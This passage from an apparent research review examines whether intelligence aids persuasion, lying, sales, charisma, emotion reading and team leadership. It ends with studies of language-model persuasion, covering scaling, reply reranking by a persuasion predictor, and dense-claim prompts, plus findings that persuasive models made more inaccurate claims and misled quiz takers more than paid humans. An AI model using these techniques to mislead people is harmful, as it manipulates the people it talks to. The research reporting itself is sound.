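In a direct test, researchers would measure the intelligence of many persuaders, randomly assign listeners to each one, and ask the listeners for their opinions before and after the conversation. Without random assignment, intelligent persuaders might do better only because they pick more receptive listeners.

Such a test would need about 190 persuaders to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .2 between intelligence and the average change of opinion. At ten listeners each, that means 1,900 conversations, which would be expensive. Adding listeners makes each persuader's score more reliable, but it can't replace adding persuaders. Contests between people and language models (covered in a later section) measure changes of opinion, but they are designed to compare people with machines, not more intelligent people with less intelligent ones.

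### Lying about one's opinions

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on lying. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) asked 400 Polish adults for their views on twelve divisive topics and chose two on which each person had a clear position. Participants argued for both their real view and the opposite one, speaking for at least two minutes per side on one topic and writing a text for each side on the other. They knew that other people would try to guess their true opinions. Three people then read each text or transcript and judged whether it expressed the participant's real view.

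The participants also took a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is closely related to *g*. Higher scorers told more credible lies when they spoke, but not when they wrote. Speakers had to start as soon as they learned the topic, whereas writers could plan and edit. Intelligence may therefore help liars mainly by making improvising easier, and less intelligent people may catch up when they have time to prepare.

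The result could be partly luck. The researchers also tested verbal fluency, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks, and none of these mattered. Testing four abilities on two kinds of statement gives about a one in three chance that at least one relation will reach the usual 5% threshold by accident. But the researchers had predicted that any advantage would be larger in speech.

The judges also read transcripts, so a steady voice or an honest face could not help anyone. They judged only whether the author was sincere, and a reader can believe that someone opposes a new tax without coming to oppose it too.

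Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 55 people each told three stories about their own lives, one of them invented. Intelligence was unrelated to how many raters they fooled. But with so few people, researchers would miss a true correlation of .2 about two times in three.

Even a large difference in intelligence may not matter much for lying, because most people already lie well. A meta-analysis of 247 samples, cited by Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, found that people tell lies from truth with 54% accuracy, close to the 50% they would get by guessing.

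Willingness to lie is a separate matter. In Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues (2017), *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive*, 76 people lay in a brain scanner and answered questions from eight imaginary speed-dating partners. The partners came in pairs with opposite attitudes, such as a devout Catholic and a committed atheist. After each answer, a smiling or frowning face showed whether the partner agreed. The researchers told participants they could earn up to twice the basic payment by making every partner want a real date, either honestly or by adapting their answers.

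The participants had stated their real attitudes the day before, so the researchers could calculate the percentage of disagreements with the partners that each person hid by feigning agreement. In another experiment, 44 people were interrogated about an outdoor game they had played, and complete honesty guaranteed them only about €3. Across three experiments of this kind, disagreeable people and intelligent extraverts were the most likely to lie.

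Sarzyńska and colleagues suggest that intelligent people lie more because they have learned that their lies work. Their experiments could not confirm this, because the speed-dating partners were computer characters with fixed reactions that always smiled at feigned agreement, however clumsy it would have seemed to a real person. The samples were also small for a result that depends on a combination of two traits.

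Outside the laboratory, someone who is more willing to lie can look like a more skilled liar. Suppose Ann tells two lies a week and Ben tells six, and people believe half of each person's lies. Ben deceives people three times as often as Ann even though he is no better at lying.

### Salespeople's ratings and their recorded sales

Selling is the kind of persuasion that companies record best. Vinchur and colleagues (1998), in *A Metaanalytic Review of Predictors of Job-Performance for Salespeople*, pooled studies of what predicts success at it, separating supervisors' ratings from objective sales:

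| Characteristic | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with recorded sales |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | .40 | .04 |
| Age | .26 | −.06 |
| Potency (the forceful side of extraversion) | .28 | .26 |
| Achievement (the ambitious side of conscientiousness) | .25 | .41 |

The more intelligent of two salespeople therefore has a 63% chance of getting the better rating, but only a 51% chance of selling more. If sales figures measure persuasion, intelligence seems to give salespeople almost no advantage with customers.

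Noise in the sales figures doesn't explain the gap well. Sales depend on the territory, the economy and luck, which weakens every correlation with them, but achievement still correlates .41 with recorded sales, so the figures are reliable enough to reveal a useful trait. Statistical corrections can't explain the gap either. Personnel psychologists in the 1990s often overcorrected for range restriction, which may have inflated the .40, but that correction would raise both figures by about the same factor.

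The supervisors may have mistaken intelligence for skill at selling, since a salesperson who gives clever answers in meetings looks competent. They may also have valued contributions that sales figures leave out, such as training colleagues or solving a customer's technical problem. Age shows the same pattern as intelligence and fits either explanation, because older staff may have more prestige and more knowledge to share.

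The meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues found no such gap for leaders. Intelligence correlated about equally with objective measures of leadership and with people's perceptions of it. One possible reason is that a leader can improve results by planning and organizing, whereas a sale always depends on the customer's decision. If so, intelligence helps more with solving problems than with changing people's minds.

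Sales are still an imperfect measure of persuasion because they also depend on effort. Suppose two salespeople each convince 10% of the customers they visit. If one visits 60 customers and the other 40, the first makes six sales and the second four, although they are equally persuasive. The effect of effort on sales may be why achievement predicts them so well.

Later evidence gives somewhat more support for intelligence as a predictor of sales performance. In research from 1982 to 2008, the two had a correlation of .23 after correction for unreliable measurement. But that figure comes from only 12 of the more than 2,000 correlations on the causes of sales success, and it combines recorded sales with ratings, so it does not explain the earlier gap.

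### When intelligence helps a salesperson

An average near zero can hide opposite effects. In *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008) proposed that intelligence improves sales performance among salespeople who are good with people and lowers it among those who are not.

Their first study covered all 171 salespeople at a Dutch company that sold print advertising. The salespeople took a 20-minute test of nonverbal reasoning and rated their own social competence on statements such as "I deal effectively with people". The company supplied each person's sales for the previous year, and the researchers subtracted that person's target. More intelligent salespeople sold slightly less relative to their targets (*r* = −.16), so the more intelligent of two salespeople had a 45% chance of doing better on this measure.

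The second study covered 107 people from 31 firms that sold more complicated products and services to other businesses, in fields such as banking, consultancy and IT. Some firms were reluctant to release sales figures, so managers rated each person's sales instead, using the records as a guide. Intelligence had no relation to these ratings (*r* = .01).

The researchers then fitted an equation of the form

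performance = *a* × intelligence + *b* × social competence + *c* × (intelligence × social competence) + other factors.

The product term lets the effect of intelligence depend on social competence. If all the measures are in standard deviations (SDs), one extra SD of intelligence changes performance by *a* + (*c* × social competence). In both studies *c* was .24 and statistically significant. For the advertising salespeople, *a* was −.06, so an extra SD of intelligence went with .18 SDs more sales among those one SD above average in social competence and .30 SDs fewer among those one SD below.

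The table shows the performance that the published coefficients imply, in SDs from the average. "High" and "low" mean one SD above and below average.

| Intelligence | Social competence | Advertising (recorded sales) | Business services and products (managers' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.19 | +0.40 |
| High | Low | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| Low | High | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Low | Low | +0.29 | +0.08 |

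In both studies, the worst performers combined high intelligence with low social competence. Verbeke and colleagues suggest that these people overwhelm customers with information or make them feel stupid, so the customers stop talking about what they need. This resembles the claim that followers reject leaders who are much more intelligent than they are, but here the disadvantage disappears if the intelligent person also has social skills.

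It is less clear who sold the most. Verbeke and colleagues conclude that it was people with high scores on both traits, but the coefficients imply that advertising salespeople with low scores on both did slightly better. The researchers do note that the low scorers sold a lot, and suggest that this is because such salespeople don't intimidate anyone and because a simple product with a ready-made sales script demands little from the seller.

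One reason for caution is that people who say they deal effectively with others may simply be confident. Social competence on its own also had almost no correlation with the advertising salespeople's results. The researchers also tested how intelligence combined with three thinking styles. Intelligence combined with a liking for inventing new solutions was associated with clearly lower sales in the first study (−.23) but not in the second (.07), so results of this kind don't always replicate.

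Selection bias like that at the hypothetical firm in the first section seems less of a problem here, because intelligence and social competence were almost uncorrelated in both samples (.03 and .04).

If the pattern is real, it could explain why intelligence has such a small average effect on sales. Judging by the first study's figures, extra intelligence helped only the roughly 40% of salespeople who were at least a quarter of a standard deviation above average in social competence.

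### Charisma and mental speed

People sometimes follow others because they find them compelling. In 2016, the psychologist William von Hippel and colleagues tested whether this charisma comes from thinking quickly. They recruited groups of friends, with 199 students in the first study and 218 in the second, according to Pacific Standard's *A Quick Wit and a Silver Tongue*. The friends rated each other and took an intelligence test.

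The researchers measured mental speed by asking 30 easy questions, such as "Name a precious gem". Fast participants answered in about 400 milliseconds and slow ones took more than 900, von Hippel says in Harvard Business Review's *Fast Thinkers Are More Charismatic*. Participants in the second study also located a dot or identified a pattern as fast as they could. Friends rated the faster participants as more charismatic, and this held after the researchers adjusted for intelligence and personality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*.

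The link between mental speed and charisma comes partly from how charisma was measured. The charisma score combined friends' ratings of how charismatic, funny and quick-witted a person was. Friends who notice that someone answers fast will naturally call that person quick-witted, even if they find them no more compelling than anyone else. Mental speed did not predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or interpreting other people's feelings.

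Von Hippel had expected IQ to matter more than speed, but IQ did not predict charisma once the researchers controlled for speed. Intelligence could still make people more charismatic, because intelligent people tend to think faster, and controlling for speed removes any effect that works through it. Suppose intelligence correlates .3 with speed, speed correlates .3 with charisma, and intelligence has no other influence on charisma. Intelligence then correlates .3 × .3 = .09 with charisma overall and zero among people who are equally fast. With a correlation of .09, the more intelligent of two people has a 53% chance of being the more charismatic one.

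Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues (2024) found a clearer role for intelligence in *Charisma is a costly signal*. They measured charisma signalling, or how charismatically a person communicates, for example through symbolic language. They theorise that this takes creativity and expertise, so it is easier for intelligent people and hard for others to fake. The data came from an experiment with 1,998 members of the public, who had a financial incentive to do well, and from 134 public service leaders and 41 American presidents.

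In all three groups, more intelligent people signalled more charisma. One extra SD of intelligence was associated with about 8% more signalling among the members of the public, 11% more among the public service leaders, and 6% to 12% more among the presidents, depending on the analysis. Personality was unrelated to signalling in the first two groups. The presidential figures deserve the least weight because they rely on estimates of intelligence.

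Von Hippel's team measured how people come across to friends who have known them for some time, while Akstinaite and colleagues scored the communication itself. An intelligent person might produce an excellent speech and still seem slow and dull to friends.

In a field experiment, workers who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17% more than workers who heard a standard one. But a speech written to be charismatic may differ far more from an ordinary speech than an intelligent person's speech differs from an average person's. An 8% difference in signalling could therefore have a much smaller effect on an audience, or no noticeable effect.

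### The listener's intelligence

Psychologists know more about how the listener's intelligence affects persuasion than about how the speaker's does. In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled the available studies and found that less intelligent listeners were easier to influence. This suggests that intelligence makes people harder to persuade, but the theory behind the research is more complicated.

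The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A listener must first take in and understand the message, then accept its conclusion. Intelligent people are more likely to understand a message because they follow arguments better, but less likely to accept it because they find more flaws and know more counterarguments. The chance of persuading someone is the chance that they understand the message multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they understand it.

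The invented numbers below show how this can produce a peak in the middle.

| Listener's IQ | Understand a difficult message | Accept a message they understand | Persuaded by the difficult message | Persuaded by a simple message that everyone understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 45% | 36% | 45% |
| 115 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Listeners of average intelligence are the easiest to persuade with the difficult message, because the least intelligent don't understand it and the most intelligent don't believe it. With the simple message, persuasion depends only on whether listeners believe it, so they become steadily harder to persuade as intelligence rises.

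Rhodes and Wood could not test whether such a peak exists. Doing so takes at least three levels of intelligence, because a comparison of only a less and a more intelligent group can miss it. In the table, the difficult message persuaded 24% of people in the first row and 25% in the last, so a researcher who compared only those two rows might conclude that intelligence makes no difference. The decline that Rhodes and Wood found is what the theory predicts if most of the messages were easy to understand.

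The theory also allows for messages that persuade intelligent people more. Suppose an argument is difficult but so strong that 60% of the people who understand it accept it, whatever their IQ. It would then persuade 24%, 48% and 60% of the three groups. A correction of a false news report can work like this, because readers have to understand why the new information invalidates the old.

In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) tested such corrections in two online experiments with 355 and 725 people. Participants in the main group read an invented article about an Estonian technology company that had let its employees choose their own working hours. The article said the project had failed and caused financial losses. Participants then gave their opinion of flexible hours and solved ten logic problems, a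 measure of fluid intelligence. Next, they read a correction from a fictitious fact-checking website, which said the losses came from expired supply contracts, and gave their opinion again. A control group read a neutral article and no correction.

The correction made opinions of flexible hours more favourable, and its effect was larger among people with better reasoning scores. One extra SD of fluid intelligence was associated with .15 SDs more attitude change in the first experiment and .17 in the second. Intelligence was unrelated to opinion change in the control group, so more intelligent people were not simply more likely to change their opinions in general. Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, made no clear difference to the size of the correction's effect.

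The effect of intelligence was small. In the first experiment, the correction improved opinions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale compared with the control group, and an extra standard deviation of intelligence added about .07 points. The difference in slope between the main group and the control group fell just short of statistical significance in that experiment but was significant in the larger one.

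Hutmacher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Participants read that a young woman had stolen drugs and later learned that this was untrue. Those who did better on a vocabulary test dropped the bad impression completely, while it still affected the others' opinion of her.

More intelligent people are therefore not always harder to persuade. But in these experiments the second message gave readers a good reason to change their minds. If the fact-checkers' correction had been weak or misleading, the best reasoners might have been the least likely to accept it.

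## Reading other people and running teams

Persuading, selling and bargaining all seem easier for someone who can tell what other people think and feel. If this skill is mostly general intelligence, intelligent people should have an advantage in all three. Tests of the skill correlate with IQ, but not strongly. Experiments that randomly assign people to teams show that intelligence and social perception can each make a person more useful to a team, though some experiments show only one of these effects.

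### What the tests ask

The best-known test of social perception is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test. Each item is a photograph of only the area around a person's eyes, with four words to choose from. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* gives "irritated", "sarcastic", "worried" and "friendly" as examples. Participants in *Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) scored an average of 18.5 correct answers on a 26-item version, compared with the 6.5 expected from guessing.

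The test's designers chose a word as the correct answer for each photograph and kept the items on which most people agreed with their choice. Nobody recorded what the people in the photographs felt, so someone who reads eyes better than most people do could be marked wrong for an accurate answer. The test may therefore be a poor measure of exceptional ability.

Emotional intelligence includes understanding and managing emotions as well as perceiving them. One ability test of emotional intelligence, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, describes events in words. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) quotes an item in which Eve's irritating neighbour moves to another state. Test-takers choose whether Eve is most likely to feel regret, hope, relief, sadness or joy. The correct answer is relief, because the test follows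 a theory in which people feel relief when something unpleasant ends.

Other researchers ask people how well they understand others. In a meta-analysis of 85 studies, cited by Hendel and Brysbaert, these self-ratings correlated at only .10 with test performance.

### The overlap with general intelligence

*Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of the Eyes Test and found an average correlation of .24 with intelligence. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2020) pooled 471 results from emotion recognition tests in general and found a correlation of .19, according to Clearer Thinking, an organization that runs psychology studies. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two people has a 56% chance of being better at recognizing emotions.

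Both correlations are too low because the tests are short and noisy. Hendel and Brysbaert found a reliability of .64 for a newer version of the Eyes Test. If the intelligence tests have a reliability of .90, the corrected correlations are about .25 and .32.

Some ability tests overlap more with intelligence. Hendel and Brysbaert cite correlations of about .4 between a video test of emotion recognition and both vocabulary and reasoning, and .5 between vocabulary and the test with Eve's neighbour. John Mayer, a pioneer of the field, and his colleagues put the correlation between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities, such as mathematical ability, at .6 after correcting for measurement error. They regard emotional intelligence as one part of general intelligence, on the same level as these other abilities.

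Even a correlation of .6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, so two equally intelligent people can differ a lot in how well they read a face. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* (Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer, 2017) reports tests of 214 people, in which fluid intelligence and sensitivity to fine sensory differences each explained a separate part of emotion recognition.

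### Whether the tests measure vocabulary

One objection is that people may fail an item because they don't know the words. In *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, Peterson and Miller (2012) gave 42 students the Eyes Test, a short intelligence test and a test of memory for faces. Verbal IQ helped predict Eyes Test scores, but memory for faces did not. Researchers can reduce this problem by explaining the words, as Weidmann and Deming did by giving participants links to an online dictionary.

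Vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation. Baker and colleagues found that the Eyes Test correlates about equally with verbal and nonverbal intelligence. One of the four emotion tests that Hendel and Brysbaert used has only six simple answers, such as "anger" and "fear", but it still clustered with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge.

Hendel and Brysbaert raise a more serious doubt about whether these tests measure social skill at all. They gave the four tests to 227 adults aged 30 to 60, along with questionnaires about friendships, loneliness, satisfaction with life and confidence in company. People who did well on the emotion tests reported no better social lives. Those who were better at recognizing emotions in videos were somewhat less confident socially (*r* = −.30).

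However, the questionnaires record only how people see themselves, and their friends or colleagues might answer differently. Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study of police officers in which those who were better at recognizing emotions in body-camera videos used force less often. But the link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the officers' shifts and precincts.

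### Judging how intelligent someone is

Recognizing intelligence is a different kind of social perception, and could help a leader decide whom to hire or whose advice to trust. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Christoph Heine and colleagues showed 198 people 50 one-minute videos of strangers whose intelligence had already been tested. The strangers read a weather report aloud, explained the word "symmetry" or did a similar task. After each video, the participants rated the stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale.

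Participants counted as good judges if their ratings of strangers' intelligence closely followed the strangers' test scores. More intelligent participants were better judges, with a correlation of about .21 between intelligence and accuracy, according to *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post from RiotIQ, a company that sells an IQ test. The more intelligent of two people therefore has a 57% chance of being the better judge. People who were good at perceiving emotions also judged more accurately. Women did no better than men, and empathy made no difference.

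Good judges paid attention to how clearly the strangers spoke, what they said and which words they used. This may be one reason intelligence helps, since people need a good vocabulary to notice someone else's. But 72% of the participants were university students, many of them in psychology, and one minute of video gives much less information than a manager usually has.

### What one person adds to a team

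To find out whether these abilities help a team, researchers have to separate a person's contribution from the luck of having good teammates. Weidmann and Deming did this by randomly assigning each person to several teams, much as Elfenbein and colleagues had each student negotiate with several partners.

The 255 participants first worked alone on three tasks: memorizing material, finding the maximum of an unknown function by trying out numbers, and solving visual puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. They then did similar tasks in 343 teams of three, with each person joining up to four teams. The researchers predicted each team's score from what its members had achieved alone. Suppose the predictions for Ann's four teams are 12, 13, 11 and 12, but the teams score 14, 14, 13 and 13. They beat their predictions by an average of 1.5 points, and because only Ann was in all four, she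 probably deserves some of the credit.

Weidmann and Deming call people like Ann team players. Having a teammate one SD above average on their measure of this raised a team's score by .13 SDs, about two thirds as much as having a teammate one SD better at the task itself. The measure correlated .16 with the Eyes Test but only .05 with IQ.

Intelligent people still improved their teams' results, mainly by solving problems well, which requires no influence over anyone. Without the adjustment for individual skill, a person's effect on the team correlated .37 with IQ and .30 with the Eyes Test. The adjustment removes most of the benefit of intelligence because one of the three individual tasks was an intelligence test. The difference between .16 and .05 is also small enough to be due to chance in a sample this size.

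The memory task gives better evidence of influence. In 92% of the teams, each member memorized different material, so teammates could not help each other remember it. People still scored .09 SDs higher for each SD increase in their teammates' average Eyes Test score. Teams with a strong team player were also less likely to rush the visual puzzles and hand in their answers early (5% compared with 13%). Weidmann and Deming suggest that strong team players get their teammates to try harder. The effect is small, but the teammates had no financial incentive to do well.

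### Managers chosen by lottery

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues used the same approach to study managers in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025). They recruited 555 participants at the University of Essex, mostly students, and made 186 of them managers. Each manager led about four randomly assigned teams of two workers. The workers received a fixed payment, while the manager's bonus depended on the team's score.

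The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was its score on the kind it did worst on. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. Assigning the work well takes some thought, even in a simpler task with two workers and two kinds of problem. Suppose Ann can solve 10 numerical or 9 spatial problems, and Ben can solve 8 numerical or 2 spatial ones. If the manager gives Ann the numerical problems because Ann is best at those, and Ben the spatial ones, the team scores 2, whereas it would score 8 if they swapped.

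In about half of the sessions, the researchers chose the managers by lottery. Among these 90 managers, performance correlated .22 with fluid intelligence and .23 with economic decision-making skill, measured by a game about assigning imaginary workers to tasks. Performance had no relation to scores on the Eyes Test (−.02). The researchers adjusted these figures for how well the managers and their workers solved the problems alone, so they describe what intelligence adds to managing itself.

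The true correlation between intelligence and managing could be much stronger than .22, because four short sessions are a noisy measure of a manager. The researchers estimated that a manager one SD better than average raises the team's score by .22 SDs. After the adjustment for skill, the other influences on a team's score have a combined SD of about .9, so a manager's average over four teams has a reliability of only about .19. Dividing the correlation of .22 by the square root of .19 gives about .5. But with 90 managers, the observed correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .01 to .41, so the corrected one could be anywhere from almost zero to above .9.

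In the other sessions, the people who most wanted to be manager got the job. Their teams scored .13 SDs lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that people who want to be in charge perform worse, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .09). Still, the result makes it unlikely that choosing volunteers improves performance by more than a trivial amount.

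Overconfidence may be part of the problem. People who wanted to be in charge overrated their own performance more than others did, by .41 SDs. Among the volunteers who became managers, those who rated their people skills higher tended to do worse on the Eyes Test (*r* = −.37), and those who were more extraverted tended to be worse managers (*r* = −.23).

### Managers outside the laboratory

The researchers used LinkedIn to trace the later careers of 73 of the managers, who averaged .25 promotions a year. Each extra SD of managerial performance in the experiment was associated with .16 more promotions a year. An extra SD of fluid intelligence was associated with .13 more, which is a large difference, though it comes from few people.

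Intelligence did not predict store managers' success in a South American grocery chain. Weidmann and colleagues estimated each manager's effect on sales from how sales changed when managers moved between stores. Among 94 managers, those who scored one SD higher on economic decision-making skill had an effect .19 SDs higher on average. Neither fluid intelligence (−.03) nor the Eyes Test (−.15) was clearly related to this effect. But the company had already selected these people as managers and did not move them at random, so selection bias could hide a benefit of intelligence.

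The researchers now put less emphasis on intelligence. The abstract of an early version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), lists both economic decision-making skill and fluid intelligence as predictors of good management, but the abstract of the version published in an economics journal, *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026), lists only decision-making skill.

### Leading people and leading language models

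In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) wanted a cheaper way to measure leadership. They had 249 people each lead six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. About half of the leaders started with the human teams and the rest with the AI teams.

The teams solved puzzles such as identifying a strange fish from five possible species. Each member had some clues that nobody else had, and some of the clues were useless. Followers could write only to the leader, who had to collect the information, combine it and give a probability for each species. Leaders one SD above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for leaders one SD below.

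People who led humans well also led AI agents well. The two scores correlated .67, or .81 after correction for unreliable measurement. Fluid intelligence, economic decision-making skill and emotion perception were among the strongest predictors of both. Emotion perception, measured with pictures of faces, correlated .45 with success in leading humans and .37 with success in leading AI agents.

These correlations are surprising because the teams communicated only by text, so the leaders had no faces to read. The emotion test must measure more than the ability to read faces. General intelligence is part of it, since the test's correlation with success in leading AI agents falls from .37 to .24 when adjusted for fluid intelligence. The rest might be careful attention to what others write, or just willingness to try hard on tests and puzzles.

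The best leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and wrote "we" and "us" more often than others, but they did not write more words overall. Friendly, positive language correlated with better results in human teams, but less strongly with AI agents.

### Why intelligence can matter more here than in ratings

The table compares how well the two abilities predicted a person's effect on a team.

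| Who and what | Fluid intelligence | Emotion perception |
|---|---|---|
| Team members, total effect | .37 | .30 |
| Team members, adjusted for skill at the tasks | .05 | .16 |
| Managers chosen by lottery, adjusted for skill | .22 | −.02 |
| Managers who wanted the job, adjusted for skill | .29 | .19 |
| Leaders of human teams, total effect | Among the strongest predictors | .45 |

The correlation of .37 is well above the .21 that Judge and colleagues found for leadership, a figure based partly on ratings. People who rate a leader can give credit for charm or confidence, which a puzzle score doesn't measure. Extraversion predicts leadership in general slightly better than intelligence does, but it didn't help the managers chosen by lottery (−.07).

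Studies of existing managers have a selection bias that can hide part of the benefit of intelligence. The lottery also avoids this bias, but random assignment to teams can lower the estimate because it stops the brightest managers from getting the best teams.

The figures are also high because the teams solved problems much like those in intelligence tests. A manager who has to calm two feuding employees or keep a good worker from leaving may need other abilities more.

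### Running a team and gaining power

A good score in these experiments shows that a person can get results from people who have already agreed to cooperate. The researchers appointed the leaders, and the followers had no reason to resist them. Nobody had to win over an opponent, defeat a rival or persuade people to act against their own interests. In the puzzle experiment, the followers wanted the leader to have their clues, but people in a real power struggle often hide what they know.

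The sessions were also too short for anyone to build up power. A manager worked with each team for about 15 minutes and could not hire allies, dismiss critics or save up favours. Over several years, intelligence might matter more, because a person could plan further ahead, or less, because others would have time to organize against that person.

In the sessions without a lottery, people could become managers only by wanting the job more than others did. People one SD higher in fluid intelligence scored an average of .23 points higher on the ten-point scale of how much they wanted it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was .49 points for extraversion and .42 for willingness to take risks.

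## Language models: whether more capable systems persuade more

Studies of human persuaders compare people of fairly similar ability, and hardly any randomly assign listeners to persuaders of known intelligence. Studies of language models avoid both problems, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to models that range from barely coherent to highly capable. Larger models change opinions more, but only by a few points for each tenfold increase in size or computing power. The best recent models are also more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation, apparently because they supply far more information in the same time.

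### How the experiments work

In the usual design, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as one supporting a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. They then read a message from a model instructed to argue for one side, or chat with it, and rate the statement again. A control group reads nothing or chats about something neutral. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 61 after the persuasive chat and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two increases, 10 points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in five could have moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

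### Single messages in 2024

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words each on ten American policy issues. Then 25,982 American adults gave their opinions after reading one of these messages, a message written by a human researcher, or nothing.

A message from a model of average size shifted opinions by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it) added about 2.9 points, or 1.26 points per unit of the count's natural logarithm. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers, and the two most advanced models of the time were not clearly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters.

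Most of the gain seems to have come from basic competence. The researchers scored whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. If a competent message shifts opinions by 8 points and a failed one by none, a small model that fails half the time averages 4 points, while a larger model that never fails averages 8, even though its competent messages are no more persuasive. The leading models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected further growth in size to add little. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only single messages.

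### Conversations

A year later, many of the same researchers tested conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages from the same models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The chats averaged nine minutes. The computing power used to train the models varied more than 10,000-fold.

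The researchers also varied the models' instructions and their post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The table shows what each change added.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the computing power, models with identical post-training | 1.8 |
| New post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 3.5 |
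| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

Among models that AI companies had post-trained themselves, ten times the computing power added only 0.3 points, and the true figure could be zero. Each company trains its models differently, which can hide or outweigh the effect of size. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both thought to be much larger.

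The fourth row of the table describes a technique that takes relatively little computing power. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, which had taken about 50 times as much computing power to train. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

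### Dense claims and their accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across experimental conditions. Models told to give information persuaded more than those told to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or listen sympathetically. Some of these other strategies worked less well than no strategy.

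The result may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the information instruction helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but gave no overall advantage across models. Of the four main models, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. The newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

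Models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones.

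### Against people paid to persuade

Early comparisons between models and people gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences in context, such as the topic, largely explained the disagreement. Many of the human persuaders also had little reason to try.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, while a human or Claude argued over chat for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. They chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

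The accuracy figures show the effect better, because people often choose the right answer without help. Those who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points with Claude and by 8 with a human. Another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, but it too was better at misleading quiz takers.

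Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last, mainly because people became harder to mislead. After people saw through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop after they saw through a human's false argument.

The toughest comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. About a third used human persuaders, and the rest used models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research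 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

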